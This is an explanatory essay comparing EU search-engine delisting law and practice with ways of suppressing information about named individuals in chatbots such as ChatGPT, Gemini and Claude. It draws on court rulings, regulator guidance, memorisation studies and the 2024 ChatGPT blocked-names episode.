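# What Search Engine Delisting Teaches About Suppressing Information on Individuals in Language Models

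## How delisting began, and how a language model comes to speak about a person

Delisting is the removal of a link from the results that a search engine shows for searches on a person's name. The page stays online, and other search words still lead to it. People in Europe have had a right to request delisting since 2014, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* on links to two old pages of a Spanish newspaper. Companies that offer chatbots now receive similar requests about the text their products generate. These are requests for person-specific suppression, in which the product stops stating certain information about one named person, whatever the underlying language model has learned.

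### An auction notice from 1998

In January and March 1998, *La Vanguardia*, a daily newspaper with a large circulation in Catalonia, published an announcement that named Mario Costeja González in connection with a real-estate auction to recover social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name returned links to the two pages. In March 2010, Costeja complained to Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages, or use tools to keep them out of search engines, and he wanted Google to stop showing the links. He argued that the proceedings had ended years before and that any mention of them was now irrelevant.

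The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, because the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered the announcement to attract as many bidders as possible, but upheld the complaint against Google. Google challenged the decision in Spain's National High Court, which referred the questions of EU law to the CJEU.

The CJEU ruled that a search engine operator is a controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed and is therefore responsible for the processing. Google had argued that it could not be one, because a search engine takes in everything on the web without picking out personal data, and its operator has no knowledge of those data or control over them. The court found that an operator collects data when it crawls the web, then records, organises and stores them, and discloses them in lists of results. Directive 95/46, the data protection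 law of the time, listed each of these operations as processing. They counted as processing even though the data were already public and the operator treated them like any other text. The operator was the controller because it alone decides the purposes and means of its search engine.

The court also found that a search engine interferes with a person's privacy in a way that the newspaper's original publication does not. A search on a name gives any internet user "a structured overview" of the information about that person on the web, gathered from items that would otherwise have stayed scattered, and the user can build a profile from it. The argument applies easily to chatbots, since a chatbot asked about a person returns an overview that is already written up.

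Google also argued that people should take their complaints to the publisher. The court disagreed because copies spread from site to site and some publishers are beyond the reach of EU law, so a person who first had to win against each of them would have no effective protection. It also noted that a publisher may have defences that a search engine lacks, especially the exemption for journalism. The interests at stake and the consequences for the person can both differ between publisher and search engine, so a court can weigh the same page differently for each. This is how Costeja could lose against *La Vanguardia* and win against Google over identical text. Official records can be even harder to have removed. Media Defence's *The Right to be Forgotten* describes a 2017 case in which the CJEU declined to find any general right to be forgotten from public company registers.

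### The rule, and where the GDPR keeps it

The CJEU ruled that a search engine must remove links if the information appears "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" for the search engine's purposes, considering all the circumstances. Accurate information can fail this test simply because time has passed. Lawfully published information can fail it too, and the requester does not have to show that the link causes harm. As a rule, the requester's rights outweigh both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the requester's name, though the public's interest can prevail if, for example, the requester has a role in public life. The auction notice was sixteen years old, and the court saw no particular public interest in keeping it linked to Costeja's name, but it left the Spanish court to confirm this.

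The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has since replaced the directive, and two of its articles now contain the rule. Article 17 grants a right to erasure on any of six grounds, including that the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, that the processing was unlawful, and that the person has successfully objected to it. It also lists exceptions, of which freedom of expression and information matters most here. Article 21 lets a person object, "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation", to processing based on a public task or on the controller's legitimate interests. A search engine's processing can be based on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests,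 or needs the data for legal claims.

The two articles are connected because a successful objection under Article 21 is one of the six grounds for erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, treats both as a basis for delisting. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) also note that the GDPR shifted the burden of proof. The requester had to show compelling grounds under the directive, but now the search engine must show compelling grounds for keeping the link or remove it.

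Few decisions apply Article 21 to published information. Mantelero (2026), in *One-Stop-Shop thematic case digest*, collected the final decisions in the EDPB's register of cross-border cases up to January 2026 and found 551 on Article 17 but only 80 on Article 21. Many of those 80 concern people who wanted a company to stop sending them advertising, rather than disputes over what the public may read about someone.

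### One path cut, nothing erased

Delisting does not delete the personal data themselves, as erasure would, even though Article 17 is titled "Right to erasure". The EDPB guidelines explain that the data remain on the source website and in the search engine's own index and cache. Full erasure from the index is reserved for exceptional cases, such as when a search engine ignores a publisher's instruction to exclude a page. The EDPB's short guide for search engines, *Search engine delisting* (2026), gives the example of a company directory that still lists someone who left ten years ago. The search engine should delist the directory for searches on that person's name, but the directory stays online and may still appear in searches on other keywords, such as the company's name.

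The structure of a search engine makes so narrow a cut possible. At its core is an inverted index, a table that lists, for each word, the documents in which the word occurs and the positions where it occurs. Vilella and Ruffo (2025), in *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten*, illustrate it with three tiny documents: "apple banana apple", "banana orange" and "orange apple orange". The entry for the first word is

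Index("apple") = {(1, {1, 3}), (3, {2})}

which means that "apple" occurs in document 1 at positions 1 and 3, and in document 3 at position 2. Now suppose that "apple" is a person's name and document 3 is the page at issue. Deleting the pair (3, {2}) hides document 3 from anyone who searches for "apple", while a search for "orange" still finds it. An engine can also leave the index as it is and drop the link from the list whenever the query contains the name, which is closer to the EDPB's description. In both designs the operator knows exactly what to act on: one name and one web address.

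### Learned, looked up or made up

In *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) compared language models with search engines while OpenAI still labelled ChatGPT a research preview. They concluded that companies training such models should count as data controllers, for much the same reasons as Google did in 2014. But they found that the two ways of removing something from a search engine, taking down the source page or delisting the entry, hardly work on a trained model.

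How justified that pessimism is depends on where a chatbot's statement came from. There are three possible sources, and a reader may not be able to tell them apart from the wording of an answer.

The model may have learned the fact in training. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. If many pages give the same birthplace for someone, the adjustments make that place a likely continuation after the person's name. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training text: the public internet, material from third parties, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. According to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence*, the company tries to keep private details out by excluding sites that mainly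 aggregate personal data, removing duplicates, and running a tool that masks personal information in what is left. Public training sets show why such filtering is needed. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4 English, a widely used 305-gigabyte collection of filtered web text.

Language models can repeat some of the personal information in their training data word for word. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from training documents and prompted models with the text that preceded each one. Pythia-6.9B, a fairly small open model, completed 13.6% of them exactly. The smallest model in the same family completed 2.7%, and longer training also raised the rate. This test makes recall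 more likely than ordinary use does, because ordinary users don't have the original document to paste in.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested facts closer to those a curious stranger might ask about. The study covered 200 people with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, half of them well known and half less so, and five properties such as occupation and place of birth. For each property, the study mixed the true value with 100 false ones and checked whether the model rated the true one most likely. To avoid counting guesses from the name alone as knowledge, the score subtracts what the model would predict for "This person" and for similar-looking names. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, the average memorisation rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. Because even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries and all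 15 models tested were openly available, the figures do not establish what a commercial chatbot has learned about an ordinary private person.

The product may instead have looked the fact up. With retrieval, the software runs a search when the user asks a question and gives the model the text of the pages it finds, which the model uses to write its answer. The fact need not be in the weights. According to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024), OpenAI's GPTBot crawler gathers training text, while a separate crawler, OAI-SearchBot, serves ChatGPT's search function and does not feed training. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot can therefore still appear in an answer. Retrieval also makes it harder for researchers to measure what a model has learned. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* had to add "Do not search the Internet" to the question when testing Llama 3.2.

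Retrieval is the closest of these cases to *Google Spain*. In both, an operator's software finds a page at a specific address and shows it to a user. The court's worry that scattered items can add up to a profile also applies here. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) studies that risk when language model agents gather the items.

The third possibility is that no source contains the statement. A model produces a likely continuation whether or not it has learned the fact, so it may supply a date of death it never learned. In April 2024, Zhang and colleagues used identical prompts in two separate conversations to ask ChatGPT, running the now old GPT-4, about a late professor of medicinal chemistry. The answers differed, and both gave the wrong date of death, among other errors. A model can fabricate a statement even if its training data contains no false text. Retrieval does not rule this out, because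 a model can draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate page.

Language models may be most likely to invent details about people with little presence on the web. Staufer notes that models may give inaccurate attributes when the context does not identify the person, and the study's figures show that models have learned less about lesser-known people. If this also holds for commercial products, private individuals, who usually have the strongest claim to delisting, will have more trouble with details a model fabricates than with details it recalls.

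### No entry to delete

Costeja found the problem by searching for a name, and the results showed which two links were at issue. A person who wants to know what a model has learned has no equivalent search. Zhang and colleagues observe that prompting cannot guarantee a full list of what a model's weights hold, and that there is no reliable way to reproduce a fabricated statement. Whether a fact is "in" the model is also a matter of degree. Staufer counted a fact as memorised only if the true value ranked first in all eleven phrasings of the statement. When one successful phrasing was enough, the rate for well-known people in the same LLaMA model rose above 80%.

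OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* describes the company's models as "learning machines, not databases". This is a fair description of how they store information. The weights contain no row for Mario Costeja González that an engineer could find and delete, because what the model has learned about any one person is spread over numbers it also uses for everything else. The description is less reassuring about what models output, since Subramani and colleagues got email addresses and phone numbers back verbatim. Data protection authorities disagree about whether weights contain personal data.

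Deleting a document from the training data affects only models trained afterward, and if a model fabricated a statement, there is no document to delete. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that training Meta's first LLaMA model took from December 2022 to February 2023, while the GDPR normally gives a controller about one month to act on a request. Unlearning and output filters are two attempts to avoid waiting for a new model. Unlearning tries to change a finished model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. An output filter is software that checks a prompt or an answer and blocks or edits it. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, much as delisting leaves the page unchanged.

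Google's duty in 2014 applied to a link. Costeja could copy the link into a complaint, Google could find it, and a regulator could check it. Search engines and regulators have since built a system around links, from the request form to the published statistics. A chatbot's sentence may have no address or source, and its wording can change from one conversation to the next, which raises the question of which parts of that system still work when the information to be hidden is in such a sentence.

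## What a request points to and how the block works

A person who wants Google to delist a page has to give the page's exact web address. According to Google's *Right to be forgotten overview*, the request should also include the name that brings up the page, an explanation of how the page relates to the requester and why Google should delist it, and an email address. The name is normally the requester's full name, but Google may also accept a nickname if the requester explains the connection.

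Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* describes four checks that Google makes on each request. Google first checks that it has enough information to decide, and then that the requester has a connection to a European country, such as residence or citizenship. Next, it confirms that the page appears in results for the name and that the name appears on the page. Finally, it weighs the requester's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page by that name. Some requests do not reach this last step because the web address is incomplete or the requester asks to block results for someone else's name.

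If Google grants a delisting request, it hides the page only from searches for the person's name. In Google's example, an article about John Smith's trip to Paris no longer appears in results for "john smith" but still appears for "trip to paris". If Google refuses, it sends a brief explanation, and the requester can take the case to a data protection authority.

Microsoft runs a similar procedure for Bing. Its form, *Request to Block Bing Search Results In Europe*, requires identity details, a country of residence and a signed statement. Requesters must list exact web addresses, and the address of a search results page does not count. They must also give the search name without keywords, so "John Doe" is acceptable but "Policeman John Doe" is not. Microsoft treats accented and unaccented spellings of a name as different, so requesters must submit both.

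The rule about accents suggests that Bing's block simply compares the characters of a query with a stored name. This crude method does little harm in a search engine because the name is paired with one web address. When Google hides one John Smith's article about Paris, searches for any other John Smith lose only that link, which was not about him.

### Where the link disappears

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, ordered Google to apply its delistings to every version of its search engine worldwide, and fined the company €100,000 when it refused. In 2019, the CJEU ruled in *Google v CNIL* (case C-507/17) that EU law does not require worldwide delisting. An operator must delist on the versions for all member states and, where necessary, take measures that at least seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the link through other versions. The court did not prohibit worldwide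 delisting, so national authorities and courts can still order it in a particular case.

Google now removes the link from all its European domains, such as google.fr and google.de. It also uses signals such as IP addresses to hide the link on every Google domain from users in the requester's country. If the requester lives in the United Kingdom, nobody there should see the link when searching for the name, even on google.com. A user elsewhere could still find it through a non-European domain. Bing works the same way, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft expands Bing's Right to be Forgotten (RTBF) filtering in Europe*.

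To limit a block to one country, OpenAI would have to rely on users' locations, because ChatGPT has no separate French or German edition. OpenAI says that a successful removal request prevents the data from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, and it mentions no territorial limit. Taken literally, that is broader than delisting, because it would apply in every country and cover answers to any question, not only questions that contain the person's name.

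### A chatbot request, step by step

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a procedure that looks familiar from search. People can ask whether or not they have an account. The grounds are that the information is "inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant, or no longer appropriate", which is close to the CJEU's wording in *Google Spain*. In OpenAI's privacy portal, the requester chooses "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses" and supplies:

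- the personal details that appear in the responses
- links to the specific chats
- detailed reasons for removal
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID
- a contact email address

OpenAI also recommends including the addresses of any web pages that the chats cite. It does not list proof of a European connection among the items to submit, although it assesses each request under the applicable privacy laws. It then weighs factors much like Google's. Requesters who are unhappy with the outcome can complain to a data protection authority.

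Google receives the address it will block, but a link to a chat gives OpenAI only an example of what to prevent. The chat records one answer that ChatGPT has already given, and blocking that record would not affect the new answers that users get in later chats. OpenAI has to work out from the example which of those answers to prevent.

The example may also be hard to get. Fortune (2023) reported that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned from members of the public that ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had exposed the bribes. Someone who hears about an answer this way must get a saved copy of the conversation from the other user or try to get ChatGPT to repeat it.

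### What the other companies offer

Google has a separate route for Gemini, its chatbot. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers, updated in October 2026, people with rights under laws such as the GDPR can object to the processing of their data or ask Google to correct inaccurate data in Gemini's responses. They can use Google's help centre or choose "Report legal issue" below the response. With the second option, they don't have to document the response elsewhere.

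It is less clear how requests apply to AI Overviews, the generated summaries among Google's search results, and AI Mode, its conversational search. Google says that delisting covers Google Search, Image Search, Video Search and Google News, but it doesn't mention either feature. Its list of Gemini Apps doesn't include them either. Since both are part of Google Search, a delisted page may well no longer be used in summaries about the requester. But Google doesn't promise this or explain what a requester should do about a sentence in a summary that matches no link.

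Microsoft leaves a similar gap, since neither the Bing form nor *Submitting privacy-related requests to block results in the EU* mentions Copilot, its AI assistant. However, Microsoft says its Copilot Search feature combines Bing's search results with language models. If Bing removes a link before the results reach the model, the delisting automatically applies to Copilot Search too. If Bing removes the link afterward, the model may already have used the page.

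When someone objects to something in a response from its chatbot Claude, Anthropic asks for screenshots or details of the response, the prompt that produced it, and any web addresses it cited. The prompt is useful because a reviewer can run it again. Anthropic promises to answer GDPR requests within one month, or within three if they are complex. It promises only "a reasonable effort" to correct inaccurate output and warns that correction may not always be possible. xAI's European terms for its chatbot Grok (xAI, 2025) contain nearly the same warning, and xAI also accepts requests from people who don't use its products.

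A person may need to file with several companies. For Grok, xAI sends parts of users' input to Brave Software, which runs its own search engine, and includes Brave's results in its service. A page that Google and Bing have delisted could therefore still reach Grok.

### Names that ended the conversation

The companies say much more about how to file a request than about how they carry one out. The simplest technique is an output filter that looks for a name as a string of characters and stops the answer when that name appears. In late 2024, the public discovered that ChatGPT had such a filter.

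On November 26, a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT would not say "David Mayer". Anyone who typed the name into a prompt got an error message, and the chat ended. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same result for Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, two American law professors. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, users who asked who David Mayer was saw ChatGPT begin an answer, then stop and delete it. This suggests that a filter checked the text as the model produced it.

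Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added CNBC news anchor David Faber, Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza and Brian Hood to the list of names. It found that none of the names caused errors in OpenAI's service for software developers, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT product and the underlying model could still write every name.

The reasons for the blocks are only partly known. Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and Ars Technica reported that the company settled that April by agreeing to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, but he told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that the company had never contacted him. Scorza had written publicly about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's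 Banned Names* concluded that OpenAI had apparently responded by blocking his name. Zittrain had made no request, and nobody could explain why Faber's name was blocked. Suing OpenAI didn't always lead to a block, since ChatGPT answered normally when Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued the company for defamation.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people "to protect their privacy". It later said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it removed the block on that name. It would not comment on individual cases. The other five names still produced errors afterwards. Entrepreneur, an American magazine, was one of the outlets that confirmed this, so OpenAI had apparently not limited the block on Scorza's name to Europe.

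Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the tool was meant to protect, or whether it was meant to protect one at all. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) describes one candidate, a theater professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias. The professor's family said that this had disrupted his travel, frozen his financial transactions and blocked his academic correspondence for years. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the error. If it was, his name was subjected to crude matching a second time.

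A name filter has the advantage of stopping any answer that contains the stored characters, wherever the information came from, so it can stop a fabricated statement that nobody foresaw. It misses answers that identify the person in another way, such as by the office they hold.

The filter causes problems mostly for other people. Ars Technica estimated that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and all of them would have had trouble using ChatGPT for anything involving their own name. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also blocks more information about the person it protects than delisting would. Turley objected to a false accusation, and ChatGPT stopped discussing his work as well. He told The New York Times that he had been "effectively erased". Delisting would have left every other page about him in place.

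### Narrower ways to hold back a fact

A classifier is a second model that reads the prompt or a draft answer and estimates how likely the answer is to disclose a particular fact about a particular person. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the product blocks or rewrites the answer. The classifier can catch a paraphrase that shares no words with the original statement, and it can let through a harmless answer about someone with the same name. It will miss disclosures that are too indirect to recognise or that emerge over several answers. Lowering the threshold reduces those misses but blocks more harmless answers, especially about namesakes who live in the same town or do the same job. The classifier also needs a description of what to look for, so the company has to keep a file of the facts that people wanted to hide.

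The product could instead add an instruction to the prompt, such as a sentence telling the model not to mention a certain person's old conviction. The model can use the rest of the conversation to identify which person the user means, and it can still answer other questions about them. But models do not always follow instructions, and the instruction itself contains the fact to be withheld, so a mistake can reveal something that the model's weights never contained. If thousands of people have made requests, the product cannot include every instruction in every prompt. It has to select the relevant ones, probably by looking for a name, and it might find none if the name is misspelled.

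When an answer relies on retrieval, the company has the page's exact address and can keep the model from retrieving it. This stops the model from repeating or misreading that page, but doesn't affect copies elsewhere, facts the model learned in training, or fabricated statements.

Excluding the page from every answer would hide it from readers interested in its other subjects and keep the publisher from reaching them. Excluding it only when the question is about the requester avoids this, but is harder to do than in a search engine. The user may refer to the person as "my new landlord" and give the name only in an earlier message or an uploaded document, and the software may write its own search query. A block modelled on delisting would have to check that query as well as what the user typed.

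### General rules before lists of names

In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the French regulator CNIL accepts filters where retraining a model would be disproportionate. It recommends general rules that prevent a system from generating personal data, rather than a "blacklist" of people who have exercised their rights. The rules should detect personal data in outputs and replace it with pseudonyms wherever the product isn't meant to supply such data. CNIL suggests tools such as named entity recognition, which finds names of people, places and organisations in text.

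The CNIL is concerned that a list can expose the people on it, because a filter changes the pattern of a system's outputs and an observer may be able to infer from the change who has objected. It therefore wants any company that does use a list to secure it and assess this risk. In the David Mayer episode, for example, users had compiled a list of blocked names within about a week, and strangers were speculating about what each person had to hide. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer in one Reddit conspiracy forum.

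General rules also protect people who have never heard of the request form. They work well for details that a chatbot rarely has good reason to give, such as a private person's home address. They are harder to write for facts that are sometimes important to the public. A rule against mentioning criminal convictions would hide a minister's convictions as well as a shop assistant's, and an exception for public figures would require the software to decide who is one. For this reason, a general-purpose chatbot will probably need some individual blocks, and the CNIL's advice allows for them.

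### Finding out what the model has learned

Before blocking anything, a company needs to know whether the information comes from the model's weights. The CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI set up an internal procedure to query the model, for example with a list of carefully selected prompts. The requester can also supply prompts that seem to reveal memorised data. For example, a public figure could ask the model to complete part of their encyclopedia biography. If the developer still has the training data, it can look for the person there first and then test whether the model reproduces what it finds.

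If the tests show that the model has memorised something, the developer should confirm this and give examples of the outputs to a requester who has asked for a copy of their data. If the tests find nothing but cannot rule memorisation out, the CNIL wants the developer to tell the requester so. It also warns that when an answer comes from a connected database, the organisation responsible for that database may not be the one that made the model.

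The CNIL leaves the choice of prompts to the developer. Staufer's 2025 study offers a more systematic method. Its dataset, WikiMem, covers 243 properties that Wikidata records about people, including spouse, blood type and "convicted of", and provides more than 5,000 sentence templates with blanks for a name and a value. Staufer designed it to find out which facts a model has learned about a given person, which most earlier work had not examined.

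The method rests on how surprising a sentence is to the model. For a sentence that links person h to value v, the model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it (strictly, to each token, which may be part of a word). Adding up the negative logarithms of these probabilities gives the negative log-likelihood, NLL(h, v), and a lower number means a less surprising sentence. Staufer's correction for guesses, with g for the generic subject ("This person") and n for the similar-looking names, then gives each value a score:

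score(h, v) = [NLL(g, v) − NLL(h, v)] − average over n of [NLL(g, v) − NLL(n, v)]

NLL(g, v) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out and leaves a simpler expression:

score(h, v) = average over n of NLL(n, v) − NLL(h, v)

The score measures how much less surprising the value is after the real name than after similar names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Vienna" has a surprise of 7.8 after the real name and 8.0 after similar names, while "Graz" has 9.5 and 14.0. Vienna is less surprising after the real name, but its score is only 0.2, while Graz scores 4.5. If Graz is the true birthplace and also scores higher than the 100 false values, the model has probably learned it.

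The results varied widely between models. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 model had memorised at least one property for 97 of the 100 lesser-known people. Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, had done so for only 54. Staufer suggests that Mistral may have filtered its training data or removed duplicates from it. Model size affected how clearly the true value stood out from the false ones more than it affected how many facts a model had memorised.

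If one phrasing of a prompt retrieves a fact, that may be enough for a company handling requests to conclude that the model contains it, because Staufer points out that under the GDPR it matters whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably foreseeable means.

The method needs a list of facts to test, so it cannot detect a fabricated accusation that nobody has thought of. Staufer tested no property as sensitive as a conviction. Adding other facts about the person to the sentence should help to distinguish people with the same name, but it lowered the measured memorisation in every model. The test may therefore be least informative for people with common names.

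### One conviction, one article, a common name

In an invented case, Martin Weber, a bookkeeper in a German town, was convicted in 2012 of taking money from a sports club. The conviction is now spent, meaning the law no longer holds it against him for most purposes. One local newspaper article reports the conviction, and thousands of other people share his name.

Weber sends Google the address of the article, his name and evidence that the conviction is spent. Google confirms that the article names him and appears in searches for "Martin Weber". It tends to favour delisting articles about spent convictions, though it also considers the age of the conviction and the nature of the crime. In this case it agrees, and removes the article from results for his name on all its European domains, and on every Google domain for users in Germany. A search for the club and the theft still finds the article.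 The removal does not harm other people named Martin Weber, and some may be glad that the article no longer appears in searches for their name.

With ChatGPT, Weber first has to produce an example of the output he objects to. If he asks who Martin Weber is, ChatGPT will probably reply that the name could refer to several people, as it did when Entrepreneur asked about David Mayer after the fix. When he adds his town and occupation, ChatGPT mentions the theft and cites the article. He then sends OpenAI a link to the chat, the article's address, his reasons and a copy of his identity card.

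Suppose OpenAI agrees too. Because the answer cited the article, the obvious first step is to exclude that page from retrieval for questions about Weber. This may be enough, since a model is unlikely to have learned much from a single local article. To check, OpenAI could turn off web search and ask about Weber in many wordings, as the CNIL recommends. If the conviction still appears, OpenAI also needs a filter.

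Suppose ChatGPT drafts 1,000 answers a month that mention a Martin Weber, and 10 of them would reveal the conviction. A name filter blocks all 1,000, including 990 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 90% of the revealing answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others does far better, blocking 9 revealing answers and about 10 harmless ones. But it still lets one revealing answer through, and more than half of the answers it blocks are harmless.

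Weber can check Google's delisting by searching for his name and looking for one link. To check OpenAI's block, he would have to ask the model about himself repeatedly in different words, and start over whenever the company released a new model.

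## How privacy is weighed against the public interest

In Martin Weber's case, both companies agreed to hide the conviction. They could reasonably have refused, since Weber handles other people's money for a living and a new client might want to know about the theft. Companies decide such cases by applying the balancing test, which weighs the requester's privacy against the public's interest in the information case by case. *Google Spain* favoured the requester in this test and gave one example of an exception, a role in public life, but left most of the details to regulators and later courts.

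### Thirteen criteria

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014) list 13 criteria, none decisive on its own, for judging complaints about refused delisting requests. The Working Party, which brought together Europe's data protection authorities until the EDPB replaced it, based the criteria on the first complaints its members received.

An authority confirms that the page appears in a search on the person's name, then considers whether that person has a role in public life. Politicians, senior officials, business people and members of regulated professions usually do. As a rule of thumb, the Working Party asks whether finding the information would protect the public "against improper public or professional conduct". Even public figures can normally keep details of their health and family out of search results.

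An authority is more likely to favour delisting if the information is false, sensitive or out of date, or if the requester was under 18 when the page appeared. Information from 15 years ago may be less relevant than information from last year. Information about someone's current work is more likely to be relevant than information about their private life. A factual error is a better reason to delist than a hurtful opinion. Evidence of harm helps a requester considerably, as does a real risk of stalking or identity theft.

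Authorities also consider whether the requester posted the information, whether a journalist published it, and whether the law obliges the publisher to make it available. They lean toward delisting results about minor offences from long ago and against delisting results about serious recent ones.

The Working Party expected delisting to have very little effect on freedom of expression, because the page stays online and people may still find it with other search terms. If a chatbot is blocked from making a statement, its users may have no other way to get that information from it.

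### When a person objects

The EDPB kept these criteria under the GDPR, but they matter less now that the burden of proof has shifted to the search engine. The requester's "particular situation" can be as ordinary as a search result that hurts their job applications. If the search engine shows no compelling grounds for keeping the link, the EDPB sees no need to examine the criteria.

A publisher's legal duty to keep a page online suggests that the public has an interest in the page, but a search engine may still have to remove the link from searches on the person's name.

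The EDPB's June 2026 guide for search engines includes an easy example of when to refuse a delisting request and one of when to grant it. A search engine may refuse a request from a high-ranking official who wants to hide a recent corruption scandal involving their office. It should normally delist an embarrassing forum post that an adult wrote at age 14.

### Sensitive facts and outdated prosecutions

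In 2019, the CJEU dealt with four harder cases in *GC and Others v CNIL* (case C-136/17). Google had refused all four requests:

- A former mayor's aide objected to a satirical photomontage about an intimate relationship between her and the mayor. Someone had posted it on YouTube while she was running for local office.
- A former spokesman for the Church of Scientology objected to an article about a member's suicide that quoted his comments.
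- A man questioned in a 1995 investigation into party funding objected to articles that mostly did not mention how the case ended. A judge had discharged him in 2010.
- A man with a seven-year sentence for sexually assaulting children objected to two reports of his trial, one of which included intimate details about him.

EU law generally prohibits processing data about matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sex life, and it restricts processing data about crimes. The CJEU ruled that these rules apply to search engines too, but only when someone asks for a link to be delisted. The search engine must then determine whether showing the link in results for the person's name is "strictly necessary" to protect internet users' freedom of information. The EDPB's guidelines use the same wording without limiting it to sensitive data.

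The CJEU's factors for weighing reports of criminal proceedings include the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time elapsed and the person's past conduct. Information about an investigation counts as crime data even if the offence is never proved.

The court also held that a search engine allowed to keep links to an outdated stage of a prosecution must arrange the results to reflect the current legal position. If Google could keep the articles about party funding, for example, it would have to put a page reporting the discharge above them. A chatbot could achieve the same thing by stating the outcome in the same sentence as the accusation.

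It is less clear that chatbot companies can wait for a request before applying the rules on sensitive data. The CJEU reasoned that a search engine is responsible for showing a link, not for the data being on someone else's page. OpenAI's product writes the text itself, so OpenAI may have a weaker claim to the same leniency.

### Two businessmen with old convictions

The High Court's *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018) concerned two businessmen whose convictions were spent under English law. The court kept both men anonymous, since naming them would have publicised what they wanted to hide. The judge, Warby, applied the Working Party's criteria to each man and ruled for one and against the other.

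NT1 was sentenced to four years in prison in the late 1990s for conspiracy to account falsely at a property business that dealt with the public. He did not accept his guilt, and he had approved blog and social media posts that misrepresented his business history and integrity. Warby found him an unreliable witness who was not always honest. Because NT1 was still in business and handling large sums, the old reports could help people decide whether to trust him, and his claim failed.

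NT2 was receiving death threats when he hired investigators to find out who was behind hostile acts against his company. He approved their plan to tap phones and hack computers. He pleaded guilty, was sentenced to six months in prison, and expressed remorse, which Warby believed was genuine. His crime did not involve dishonesty, his new business was in a different field, and he had school-age children. Warby ordered Google to delist the information about NT2's conviction.

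Warby treated the criterion on criminal offences as the most important for both men. NT1's four-year sentence was the longest that could become spent, while NT2's conviction was always going to become spent. But much of the difference between the results came from the men's later conduct and how they answered questions in court. A company would struggle to judge someone's remorse from a request form. Lawyers on both sides called their own cases "overwhelming", but even after a trial Warby found the matter "more finely balanced".

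The case might look different today because Article 21 of the GDPR would require Google to show compelling grounds for keeping the links. Warby declined to apply the GDPR, which was still six weeks from taking effect, and treated NT1's lack of compelling evidence for his objections as a point against him. Google might still win, because Warby found positive reasons to keep the links as well as weaknesses in NT1's evidence.

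### OpenAI's nine factors

OpenAI lists nine factors it may consider when someone asks it to keep personal data out of ChatGPT's responses. Each has some counterpart in the search criteria, so only the details are new.

| OpenAI's factor | Closest search criterion | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Role in public life | Role in public life | Taken over |
| Accuracy and truthfulness | Accuracy | Taken over, with missing context named explicitly |
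| Ongoing relevance | Relevance and age of the data | Taken over |
| Nature and sensitivity | Sensitive data | Altered: sensitivity adds weight, but there is no "strictly necessary" test |
| Public interest | The question behind all 13 criteria | Altered: a separate factor, newly extended to assessing professional services and expertise |
| Impact on the individual | Harm, and risk to the person | Taken over, with two criteria merged |
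| Official sources | Publisher's legal duty or power to publish | Altered: depends on where the information came from |
| Criminal convictions, allegations or misconduct | Criminal offences | Altered: newly includes misconduct that is not a crime, and does not mention seriousness |
| Children | Minors | Taken over, and also covers information created in childhood but published later |

OpenAI's reference to professional services could affect many people. The Working Party's rule of thumb was about protecting the public from improper conduct. OpenAI's wording also covers users who want to know whether someone is good at their job. That makes it easier to refuse a request from a bookkeeper like Weber, and perhaps from a dentist who wants to hide a ten-year-old complaint.

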